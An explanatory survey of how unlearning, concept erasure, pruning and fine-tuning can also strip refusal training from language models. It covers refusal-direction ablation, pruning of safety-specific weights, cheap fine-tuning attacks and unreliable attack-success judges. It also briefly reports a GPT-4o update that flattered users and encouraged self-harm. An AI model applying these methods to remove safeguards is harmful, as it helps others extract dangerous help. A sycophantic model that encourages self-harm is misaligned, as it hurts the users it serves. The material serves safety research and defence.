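# Removing knowledge and removing refusals: how the same methods protect AI models and strip their safety training

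## Safety training and the methods that remove things from a model

Machine unlearning, concept erasure and pruning are methods for removing something from a trained AI model, such as a copyrighted novel, a private person's address or knowledge about dangerous pathogens. Language models train on a large part of the public internet, and some of what they learn there could help somebody build a weapon. Developers therefore also train them to refuse requests for that kind of help.

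A model also learns its refusals, so a method that can delete what it knows about weapons might also delete its refusals to help build them. If so, every improvement in removal methods might also help people who want to remove safeguards, and the research might do more harm than good.

### What a model learns, and when

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines them as the parameters that determine how the model generates outputs. When a user sends a prompt, the model converts the text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which uses its weights to compute new lists. These intermediate results are called activations. Weights stay the same between prompts until someone changes them, but activations last only while the model processes a particular text. They encode information about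 that text, such as that it is in French or that it asks for something harmful.

Developers set a model's weights in stages. During pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words), and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model predicts each next token a little better. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Safety training comes later and uses far less data. Developers adjust the weights again, using examples and ratings of good and bad answers, until the model helps with ordinary requests and declines harmful ones.

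Safety training leaves a model's knowledge in place. According to *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025), it teaches the model when to use a capability, based on how legitimate the request looks, whereas unlearning aims to remove the capability no matter who is asking. A model trained to refuse to explain how to grow a pathogen therefore usually still has in its weights whatever it learned about growing one.

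### Who can alter a model

A hosted model runs on its developer's servers. Users send text and get text back, but they cannot change the weights unless the developer sells a service for customizing the model. The developer can check who its customers are, filter inputs and outputs, and withdraw a version that causes problems. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

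An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most come without their training data or training pipeline. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety and governance organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models. It describes release as one-directional, since a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never undo the release. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, and OpenAI cannot recall those copies.

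Anyone with a copy of a model can switch off any filter the developer shipped with it, and can also change the model itself. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), both closed and open models can have refusal safeguards, but these are much easier to remove from open models. Casper and colleagues argue that anyone can undo the safeguards of any model with enough fine-tuning (extra training of a finished model) on enough data, so a defender can only hope to make this laborious.

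Tse and colleagues add the qualification that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes serious hardware and skill, which limits who could do it. This seems right, but one skilled person can strip the refusals from a model and share the result with thousands of people who lack that skill.

There are still good reasons to release model weights openly. Outside researchers need weights to audit a model's internals, and hospitals or firms with sensitive data can run an open model on their own machines. Much research on removal methods would also be impossible without open weights.

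### Four ways to take something out

The largest family of removal methods is unlearning by training. The researcher assembles a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, with examples of what it should keep. The researcher then trains the model to perform worse on the forget set and as well as before on the retain set.

In concept erasure, researchers find the pattern in a model's activations that marks one concept and remove that pattern. The 2025 International AI Safety Report mentions "violence" and "abuse" as concepts one might remove this way. Directional ablation, the method used to make many models without refusals, is a type of concept erasure.

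Pruning deletes individual weights or neurons that seem responsible for the unwanted material. It depends on that material being stored in specific parts of the model, and there is reason to doubt that it is. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, describes an experiment in which changing randomly chosen regions of a model worked just as well as changing the regions thought to hold the knowledge.

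Finally, developers can filter hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Unlike the other methods, data filtering happens before the model is trained, so it can't be used to remove refusals from a model that someone has downloaded.

### The unlearning objective

Most unlearning by training comes down to one line, which Ren and colleagues write in nearly this form:

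L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

L is a loss, a single number that measures how far the model is from what the person training it wants. Training repeatedly nudges the weights to make L smaller.

L_forget is computed on the forget set, and it falls as the model gets worse at the unwanted material. The crudest choice is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training. Ordinary training minimizes −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct text. Gradient ascent minimizes log p, which drives p towards zero. But log p has no lower limit. It is about −0.7 when p is 0.5, about −4.6 when p is 0.01 and about −9.2 when p is 0.0001. Training can therefore always reduce the loss further, and the model can end up producing nonsense on every subject. Later variants mostly try to slow this deterioration.

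L_retain limits damage to what the model should keep. It is computed on the retain set, as either the ordinary prediction loss or a penalty on any difference between the altered model's predictions and the original's. The positive number λ sets the weight of L_retain relative to the other term. If λ is too small, the model loses a lot besides the target, and if it is too large, the model forgets very little.

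Some papers put a minus sign in front of the forget term, but the idea is the same. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) does this because it defines the forget loss as the model's error on the forget set, which the trainer wants to be large. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) still treats state-of-the-art methods as different choices of forget loss and of λ.

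The unlearning formula has no term for whether the material being removed is dangerous. It needs examples of what the model should lose and examples of what it should keep, and a person supplies both. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, include particular data, broader concepts and whole capabilities among the possible targets. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, define the goal as making a system forget "specific knowledge or behaviors" that a set of examples demonstrates. Declining a request is a behaviour, so the forget set can demonstrate refusals instead of virology, and the calculation is the same.

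Some unlearning methods teach a model to refuse. One group of methods in the survey by Ren and colleagues trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forget set, the data it is meant to unlearn. Another shifts the model's activations on those questions towards the activations it has when it refuses a harmful request.

Safeguards can be targets of unlearning even under a strict definition. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) proposes that researchers reserve "machine unlearning" for cases with a precisely specified forget set, where success means that the altered model is approximately indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on everything else. By that standard, teaching a model to refuse is not unlearning, and neither is lowering its score on a test of hazardous knowledge. But the forget set can be any subset of the training data, including the examples used in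 safety training. A model that had perfectly unlearned those examples would be equivalent to one that never had safety training.

The same mathematics applies whether a method removes hazardous knowledge or refusals, but that doesn't make the two equally hard to remove. According to Barez and colleagues, the effect of a few identifiable training examples is relatively easy to remove, knowledge spread over many documents is harder, and a capability that arises from combining several skills is harder still. Hazardous expertise is towards the harder end of this range. A habit of refusing is plausibly nearer the easier end, because the model acquired it late and from comparatively little data, though only experiments can settle that.

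A model can also lose a safeguard that nobody meant to remove. The retain term protects only what the retain set covers, and ordinary fine-tuning often has no retain term. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can weaken a model's safety training.

### Suppressed or deleted

When a model stops producing some piece of knowledge, that knowledge has been either suppressed, meaning it is still in the weights but the model doesn't express it, or deleted, meaning the model would have to learn it again.

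Refusing to answer and having forgotten the answer look alike from the outside, and the usual tests don't help much in telling them apart. Yoon and colleagues complain that most evaluations count a model as having forgotten when it fails to reproduce a reference answer. A model that refuses every question passes such a test perfectly, while one that had never seen the material might do worse, because it could get some answers partly right from general knowledge.

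Ren and colleagues sort methods by whether they aim to delete knowledge or only suppress it, but report that the methods often don't achieve their aim. Models that went through gradient ascent, which aims at deletion, have given the "forgotten" answers in response to altered prompts, and have recovered the material after further training that didn't contain it. No theory guarantees that gradient ascent deletes anything. Ren and colleagues allow that suppression may be enough to keep harmful knowledge out of a model's answers. That is reasonable for a hosted model, whose users can only send it text, but much riskier for open weights, because an adversary can keep training the model until the knowledge resurfaces.

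### Two kinds of reversal

When people worry about removal methods working "in reverse", they can mean either of two things, and it is easy to slide between them.

A technique for making a model forget can also be used to remove its refusals. This adds no knowledge to the model, but it stops the model from declining requests. How much harm follows depends on the knowledge already in its weights.

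The other is undoing a developer's attempt to remove hazardous knowledge. Attackers usually do this by fine-tuning the model. Casper and colleagues say that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone the best unlearning methods within dozens of training steps. The attack takes much more work if the developer deleted the knowledge rather than only suppressing it, because the attacker then has to find the material and teach it to the model again instead of just uncovering it.

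Refusals and knowledge call for different defences, but they interact. If a model has lost its refusals and its knowledge of pathogens has actually been deleted, it will try to answer any question about them, but its answers will be of little use. This is the best argument that removal research could be protective on balance even if it also produces tools for stripping refusals, and it depends on whether anyone can achieve such deletion.

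### Counting successful attacks

Researchers usually report how well a safeguard holds up as an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that get an answer a judge marks as harmful. If a model gets 520 such requests and the judge marks 26 answers as harmful, the rate is 5%.

The weak point is the judge, which is mostly software because reading thousands of answers is slow. Researchers use a list of refusal phrases to search for, a classifier trained to spot unsafe text, or another language model with grading instructions. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers that test language models by attacking them, and found that only five had worked out their own definition of harm and 23 gave no definition.

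They then ran eight of these automatic judges on the same 1,040 responses from two of Meta's Llama models under an attack that uses only the prompt. The judges' attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One author labelled the same responses by hand and found rates of 4.2% and 5.0% for the two models, a negligible difference. Yet one classifier rated the older model more than twice as vulnerable as the newer one, though the gap was not significant after statistical correction, and another found the reverse.

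Judges disagree partly because they define harm differently. When asked for fake news, one model produced an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear, which two judges flagged for violence and two others treated as parody. Some disagreement comes from errors, as when a classifier marked refusals as harmful because they mentioned bombs. Some also comes from the cutoff a researcher chooses on a graded scale. With one judge that scored answers from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%.

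*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit with 6,442 human-verified samples, concludes that language-model judges do only slightly better than chance on average when the outputs come from adversarial attacks. The best judge in the comparison by Wan and colleagues, however, agreed with the human labels quite well. The mix of cases probably explains part of the gap, because all eight judges in that comparison rejected 918 of the 1,040 responses and disagreed on only 112 of the rest. Performance also depends on the subject, and *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges handle explicit violence better than bad advice in regulated fields such as finance.

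Large effects still show up despite these problems. When Wan and colleagues tested directional ablation on the same requests, every judge rated it far more successful than the prompt attack, though on the newer model the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points depending on the judge. Small differences between two defences are much less reliable.

Wan and colleagues distinguish between judging whether a model complied and judging whether its answer could actually hurt anyone. For removal methods, this distinction matters more than any of these numbers. Searching for refusal phrases measures only compliance. A model that never refuses but has no hazardous knowledge would score close to 100% on that test, but close to zero if a judge checked whether its instructions would work.

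## Concept erasure and the refusal direction

Directional ablation, the original way of removing refusals by editing a model, comes from research on fairness in language software. Such software turns a text into a long list of numbers called a representation; a language model's activations are one example. These numbers often encode a person's gender even where it should make no difference. A program that sorts biographies by occupation can then rely on gender without being programmed to.

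Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed removing the attribute from the representation before any program uses it. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), uses linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the representation by a weight, adds the results and chooses a group based on whether the total passes a threshold. The weights form a vector, w, pointing in the direction along which the classifier separates the two groups.

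Rocchetti (2026), in *Removing refusal in LLMs*, gives a plain account of the steps. INLP trains a classifier to predict the attribute, removes whatever lies along w from every representation, and trains another classifier on what remains. It repeats this until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the more common group. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) writes one round as:

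P = I − wwᵀ / (wᵀw)

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is, and the second term picks out the part along w. Multiplying a representation by P therefore deletes that part and keeps the rest.

After each round, the classifier just trained gives every text the same score, so it can no longer detect the concept. After the last round, a newly trained linear classifier fails too. This result is empirical, so it is established only for linear classifiers of the kind the researcher trained, on data like the researcher's.

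Belrose and colleagues (2023) used a proof instead of trial to show that their method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), removes a concept. LEACE is closed-form: a formula gives the answer directly from averages and other statistics of the data, without rounds of training. A linear classifier trained in any of the standard ways cannot learn to tell two groups apart if their average representations are the same. LEACE therefore makes the averages equal while changing the representations as little as possible. To find the smallest change, it takes into account how the numbers in the representations vary together, which INLP's plain projection ignores, as *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) points out.

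The two approaches can give different results. Suppose each representation has only two numbers, and the averages for men and women differ by (2, 1). INLP's first classifier might put all its weight on the first number, giving w = (1, 0). After INLP deletes that number, the averages still differ by (0, 1). A second classifier can find this difference, and deleting it too leaves nothing of the representation. Removing the direction (2, 1) instead makes the averages equal in one step and leaves one dimension intact. Real representations have thousands of dimensions, so INLP doesn't wipe them out, but it can easily remove more than necessary.

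Neither guarantee covers nonlinear classifiers. For example, if the points for one group lie on a small circle and the points for the other lie on a larger circle with the same centre, the averages coincide and a linear classifier learns nothing. A classifier that measures distance from the centre still separates the groups perfectly. A language model's later layers are also nonlinear, so information that no linear classifier can find may still affect what the model does.

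### Removing one direction by hand

For a single direction, the projection is

x' = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

Here x is an activation, r̂ is a vector of length 1 in the direction to remove, and r̂ᵀx measures how far x extends in that direction.

If x = (5, 0) and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), then r̂ᵀx = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3, and the part of x along r̂ is 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4). Subtracting this from x gives x' = (3.2, −2.4). Since r̂ᵀx' = 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0, x' has no component along r̂.

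A second activation, (6.2, 1.6), differs from the first only in that it extends 5 units along r̂ instead of 3. The same calculation again gives (3.2, −2.4), so the two activations are now identical and no later layer can recover the difference between them.

The arithmetic of erasure is the same whether the direction r̂ separates texts about men from texts about women or requests the model would answer from requests it would decline. Some of the vocabulary is also the same. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* applies INLP to a table of scores from successive versions of a model. It refers to whether a prompt is harmful as a "protected attribute", the term fairness researchers use for gender or race. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) lists INLP and its closed-form refinements as predecessors of its own edit to a model's persona.

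One can subtract the component while the model runs, which leaves the stored model unchanged. Because projection is linear, one can also build it permanently into the weights, so that the model no longer writes anything along r̂.

### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues (2024) reported that a single direction mediates refusal in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. They used the resulting vector, known as the difference in means, as the refusal direction.

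Removing the component along the refusal direction made the models answer harmful requests that they would otherwise have declined, and adding the direction to the activations made them refuse harmless requests. Together, these results are much stronger evidence than a correlation that the direction helps produce refusals. A direction could predict refusals very well without helping to produce them, but then changing it would have no effect on whether the models refused.

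LEACE also gives a reason to use the difference in means. Projecting out the difference between two groups' average activations makes the averages equal, so a single projection stops linear classifiers from telling which group an activation came from. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) make this point in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* and credit the proof to the work on LEACE.

Arditi and colleagues then made the projection permanent and tested the edited models on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The results depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's text:

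| Edited model | Attack success rate with default system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |

For Llama-2, this is the difference between 36 and 127 of HarmBench's 159 standard test requests. The gap for Qwen is only 7 requests and may well be noise. Llama-2's default system prompt includes lengthy instructions to avoid harmful answers, while Qwen's just describes a helpful assistant. The most likely explanation is that the edit removed Llama-2's own tendency to refuse but left its tendency to follow instructions, including an instruction to refuse. A system prompt does little to protect an open-weight model, though, because whoever runs the model also writes the prompt.

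Removing the refusal direction changes a model's willingness to answer much more than its skill. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites an experiment where projecting out one vector raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, while the score on a set of security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. Young also describes the edit as easy to make, because it doesn't require the training on harmful data that earlier attacks used, and automated tools now perform it.

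One reason refusal depends on so little may be that safety training mostly amplifies a behaviour that pretraining had already produced. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites Kissane and colleagues (2024), who found that models already refuse a fair number of requests before any chat training, and that refusal directions from chat models also work in these earlier versions.

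### Better erasure and refusal

Researchers have also tried the more sophisticated erasure methods on refusal, but so far these have not worked much better than simple ablation. The results therefore do not suggest that progress in concept erasure leads directly to better tools for stripping safeguards.

Belrose, the lead author of the LEACE paper, was one of the three researchers who wrote *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*. Marshall and colleagues argue that directional ablation sets refusal to the wrong value. It makes the component along r̂ zero, as if zero meant "no refusal". But zero is only the origin of the coordinate system, and typical activations can be far away from it. They instead measure refusal from a reference point:

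α = r · (v − v₀) / ‖r‖²

In this formula, v is an activation, r is the difference in means, and v₀ is the average activation when the model doesn't refuse. α is 0 for a typical request that the model answers and 1 for a typical request that it refuses. The function is affine, which means it is a linear function plus a constant.

In the example above, suppose activations on harmless requests have an average component of 2 along r̂. Plain ablation turns (5, 0) into (3.2, −2.4), whose component is 0. The corrected version then adds back 2 × (0.6, 0.8), which gives (4.4, −0.8). Its component is 2, which is typical of a request the model is about to answer.

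Marshall and colleagues tested the correction on ten open-weight models and found that it controlled refusals more consistently than the older methods. The difference was greatest in one recurrent model, which processes text by updating a running memory. That model produced random characters and numbers with plain ablation but wrote coherent text with the correction. A judge that only searched for refusal phrases would have counted the gibberish as a successful removal of refusals.

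They also tried LEACE, but in preliminary experiments it didn't improve control over refusals and often made it worse. LEACE is the better method by its designers' standard, which is to hide a concept from every linear classifier while changing everything else as little as possible. There is no reason to expect the same method to also be best at changing what a model does.

INLP has a similar record. *Refusal Beyond a Single Direction* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2026) compared it with the difference in means on five open-weight chat models. INLP's own projection was consistently weaker than directional ablation at suppressing refusals, but a variant called counterfactual flipping did about as well as directional ablation. Flipping subtracts the unwanted component twice instead of once, reversing its sign. In the worked example, it turns (5, 0) into (1.4, −4.8), and the component along r̂ goes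 from 3 to −3.

Rocchetti and Ferrara then found that projection left the altered activations between the harmful and harmless clusters, while flipping moved them into the opposite cluster. The researchers suggest that a model encodes the absence of a concept differently from its opposite. This fits quite well with Marshall and colleagues' argument that deleting the refusal component from an activation does not produce the activation that a harmless request would, and that later layers may not respond to the result consistently.

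INLP usually finds several directions, but a few seem to produce most of the effect. Rocchetti and Ferrara kept most of it when they used only the leading directions. In an earlier write-up of the project, Rocchetti reported that the first direction closely matched the difference in means and that the others added "noise more than signal". That write-up deserves less weight than the later paper because it was preliminary and flipping often damaged the models' text.

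### One direction or many?

The claim that a single direction mediates refusal can mean that removing one direction is enough to end most refusals, or that the model has only one direction for refusal. Most criticism targets the second claim, which could be false even if the first is true.

Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched activation space for regions in which every direction controls refusal, and found cones. A cone contains every combination of a few basis directions with no negative weights. Negative weights are excluded because they might weaken refusals instead of strengthening them. If the basis directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane, which contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (−0.6, 0.8).

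To test a cone, the researchers sampled 256 directions from it and measured the attack success rate after ablating each one. They found cones of up to five dimensions across all the models they tested. So the difference in means is only one of many directions that control refusal. This hardly makes refusals more robust, because an attacker doesn't need to find all five dimensions if ablating one direction from the cone already works.

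Removing one of two perpendicular directions can disable a behaviour that the other also controls. The directions are independent in the arithmetic of projection, but later layers combine them in nonlinear ways. Young notes that Wollschläger and colleagues themselves showed that perpendicular directions need not act independently. Interactions between features can also help a safeguard survive. Joad and colleagues cite work on "hydra" features, which contribute to refusals only after other features are suppressed.

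In *SOM Directions are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) tested eight models and found that removing several closely related directions suppressed refusals more effectively than removing one.

*Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) used INLP to recover as many as 22 directions for refusal. Some categories of harm required more of these directions than others before the model stopped refusing. INLP keeps finding directions until it can no longer separate the two groups of prompts, and some of those directions may have little to do with refusing, so the count doesn't show that refusal has 22 dimensions.

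Joad and colleagues compared different reasons for refusing. A model may decline a request because it is dangerous, is incomplete, asks for something the model can't do, or assumes that the model has a body. The researchers computed a direction for each of 11 groups of prompts in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. The directions were clearly different. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular.

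Yet adding any of these directions had nearly the same effect. Joad and colleagues used a test set on which each unaltered model refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. Adding any of the 11 directions made Gemma 2 9B refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The choice of direction affected how the model refused more than whether it refused. For example, a direction derived from requests that treat the model as human led it to stress that it wasn't human.

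Qwen 7B was an exception that the summary "nearly identical" omits. The direction from incomplete requests had little effect on the model, which still refused 50% of the harmful prompts and 47% of the harmless ones.

The directions' effects differed more when the directions were removed than when they were added. Removing the safety direction stopped most safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the groups unrelated to safety. Removing a direction common to all 11 groups had a much broader effect and eliminated 69.5% to 87.1% of refusals of harmful prompts, depending on the model.

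Joad and colleagues explain this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. They found a small core of features that many kinds of refusal share, and many others that are specific to one style or subject. Each direction is a different mixture of these features, but the mixtures overlap in the core, so each direction can work as a general control for refusing. The finding may not hold for much larger models, which could have more redundancy.

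Young cites other work that also supports the idea that refusal can have a complicated structure and still be controlled simply. Wang and colleagues found that refusals on safety grounds can be steered along one dimension. Another study, of Llama-3-8B, found one dominant direction that governed refusal and smaller perpendicular ones, such as a direction for role-play, that adjusted it. Young concludes that even if refusal is represented in many dimensions, this doesn't prove that many directions must be removed to disable it. This seems right, so the discovery of more dimensions shouldn't by itself reassure defenders.

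*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026), however, links this geometry to how a model learned to refuse. It reports that training on refusals with more varied openings can spread refusal over more directions and make ablation less effective. If so, a single direction controls refusal partly because of how developers have trained models, and defenders could change that training.

### Recognising harm and refusing

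The difference in means between harmful and harmless requests is ambiguous because chat models refuse most harmful requests and few harmless ones. The resulting direction could therefore represent the harmfulness of the request, the model's refusal, or a mixture of the two. To separate them, researchers need cases where only one is present, such as harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

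Young cites two studies that found models encode harmfulness separately from refusal, and takes this as a sign that the difference in means mixes several signals. Joad and colleagues point to similar results. Zhang and Sun (2026) split refusal into one direction for detecting harm and another for carrying out the refusal, and Yeo and colleagues (2025) found separate sets of features for harm and refusal.

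Whether a model refuses also seems to depend on the persona it has adopted, not only on the request. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found a direction for a compliant persona that gates refusal in the two models they studied, one Qwen and one Llama.

If harm recognition and refusal are separate, a model may still recognise harmful requests after ablation stops it from refusing them. A request for help making a nerve agent could still produce activations that mark it as dangerous, but these would no longer lead the model to refuse. How much recognition survives probably varies, because ablating a direction that mixes both signals removes some of each.

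This may also help explain why INLP's projection did worse than its greater thoroughness would suggest. INLP removes every linear difference it can find between harmful and harmless prompts, including those that reflect the subject of the request or the recognition of harm. Ending refusals doesn't require removing those, and the model may need some of them to give a sensible answer. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

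If the harm signal survives when a cleverly worded prompt gets past a model's refusals, a developer that hosts the model could detect the signal in the activations and block the answer. A person who has downloaded the weights and removed the refusals can leave that check out. The model might then help with a dangerous request even though the harm signal is still present.

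## Pruning and fine-tuning that end refusals

Like directional ablation, pruning and fine-tuning can end a model's refusals. Engineers developed pruning to make models smaller and fine-tuning to adapt them to particular tasks, so it isn't obvious how much research on making models forget contributed to either.

### Finding the weights that matter only for safety

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for weights that contribute only to a model's safety. These are hard to isolate because refusing relies mostly on ordinary language ability. To decline a request for help with fraud, for example, a model has to understand the request, recognise that fraud is illegal and write a sensible reply. Deleting every weight involved in refusing would therefore also wreck the model.

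Wei and colleagues therefore scored each weight twice, once on refusals of harmful requests and once on answers to ordinary ones. They took the scores from research on compressing models. One of them, called SNIP, is

I(w) = |w · ∂L/∂w|

Here w is the weight, L is the loss on an example, and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with w. Deleting a weight sets it to 0, so the product of w and ∂L/∂w estimates how much the loss would change. A weight of 0.5 with a rate of 0.2 scores 0.1. A weight of 0.5 with a rate of 0.002 scores 0.001, and deleting it would hardly change the loss on that example.

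The researchers then listed the weights with the highest safety scores and crossed out any that also scored highly on ordinary answers. Suppose weights A, B, C and D matter most for refusing, and B, D, E and F matter most for ordinary answers. Only A and C stay on the list, and deleting them should end refusals with little effect on ordinary answers.

Wei and colleagues did something similar with ranks. A weight matrix is a sum of simple components, each of which detects one pattern in its input and writes one pattern to its output. The matrix's rank is the number of components needed. They found the components most important for refusing and used a projection to exclude from them whatever they shared with the components most important for ordinary answers.

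In Llama-2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, deleting about 3% of the weights, or about 2.5% of the ranks, raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%. Excluding the useful weights from deletion was essential. Deleting the weights with the highest safety scores without this exclusion also stopped the 7B model from refusing, but its average accuracy on six standard tests fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Three of those tests offer two possible answers and three usually offer four, so guessing would score about 0.375, which means the model had lost practically all the ability that the tests measure.

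With the subtraction, accuracy stayed above 0.5, which Wei and colleagues describe as a mild loss. That's a bit generous at the lower end, since a fall from 0.58 to 0.5 removes more than a third of the model's lead over guessing. But one of their rank edits kept accuracy at 0.58 while giving an attack success rate of 71% in normal use. They counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, so these rates measure only compliance.

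Wei and colleagues also tested whether the parts of a model that recognise harm are the same parts that make it refuse. They trained a linear classifier on each attention head, a component that passes information between positions in the text. More than half of the heads distinguished harmful from harmless requests with over 95% accuracy. Deleting the most accurate heads was less effective at ending refusals than deleting the weights found by subtraction. This fits the evidence from refusal directions that recognising harm and refusing are partly separate.

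### Freezing the weights

If a small set of weights produces refusals, a developer might protect refusals by holding those weights fixed during any later fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues tried this on the 7B model. They froze the most safety-relevant weights, fine-tuned the rest on a few harmless instructions and answers, and measured the attack success rate:

| Share of weights frozen | After 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
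|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped against the smallest amount of fine-tuning but did almost nothing against the largest, even with two-thirds of the weights frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights. This is plausible because training can still change the layers before a frozen weight, which supply its input, and the layers after it, which turn its output into a refusal.

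*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites two papers from 2025 in which freezing did preserve safety. One of them froze a block of middle layers, but Li and colleagues couldn't reproduce its method for locating those layers.

### Newer models

Wei and colleagues studied only Llama-2 chat models, and Young cautions that safety may depend on more of the weights in newer models. Later results are mixed.

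Li and colleagues tested whether the "safety region" is a fixed part of a model. They scored the weights using ten different sets of harmful requests, then divided the number of weights selected every time by the number selected at least once. Identical selections would give 1. For SNIP scores on four models, including Qwen2.5-7B, the result was between 0.28 and 0.46. Excluding weights that also matter for ordinary answers lowered it to between 0.15 and 0.26.

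These numbers are low, but ten random selections of 1% of a model's weights would have practically nothing in common. So there does seem to be a shared core, along with many weights selected only because of the requests the researcher happened to use. Li and colleagues say that their results don't refute the finding that deleting such weights ends refusals. Deleting any one of several different sets might be enough, much as ablating any one of several directions can be. Defenders would then have to protect all of the sets.

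Pruning still works on some newer models. *CircuitBreak* (Ying, 2026) reports that removing less than 0.04% of the neurons in one type of layer ended most refusals in instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, and raised the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 7.35% to 87.54%.

*Perturbation Probing* (2026) describes a similar deletion that did not end refusals. It removed 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B that looked like a safety circuit. This changed the form of the model's response on 80% of 520 harmful prompts, but the model still gave almost no harmful answers. The neurons controlled which refusal template the model used, not whether it refused.

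The same scores can also help protect models. Wei and colleagues found that deleting the weights *least* relevant to safety made the models slightly more resistant to attacks that manipulate how a model chooses its words. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) adapts Wanda, another compression score that Wei and colleagues used, to find and delete weights that contribute to unsafe answers. *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (2026) uses the subtraction to study which faults would endanger the safety of models that run on a user's own device.

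### Fine-tuning away refusals

Pruning requires access to the weights, but some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model on examples they upload. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. A GPT-4 judge scored the model's answers to 330 harmful test requests before and after fine-tuning, and the share that got the worst possible score, called the harmfulness rate, rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. None of the test requests appeared in the training examples, so the model had become willing to answer harmful requests in general.

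Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, used one graphics processor and less than $200 to fine-tune what was then the most capable open-weight model. Its refusals on a set of 783 harmful questions fell from 744 to 5, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 0.62 to 0.63. The researchers didn't publish the altered weights or the training data.

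Lermen and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small, low-rank addition to them. Wei and colleagues' rank results may help explain why such a small addition was enough. If refusals depend on a few per cent of a model's ranks, a low-rank change can cancel them.

More surprisingly, Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can also erode refusals. They fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama-2 7B's rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. A school that fine-tunes a model to be a friendly tutor could therefore weaken the model's refusals without knowing it. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may lose what it learned in safety training, or that training it to be more helpful may conflict with training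 it to be harmless.

Wei and colleagues got a rate of 94% with only 100 examples of the same data, also on a 7B Llama-2 model. But they counted every answer without a refusal phrase, while Qi and colleagues counted only the most harmful answers. The training settings may also have differed, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

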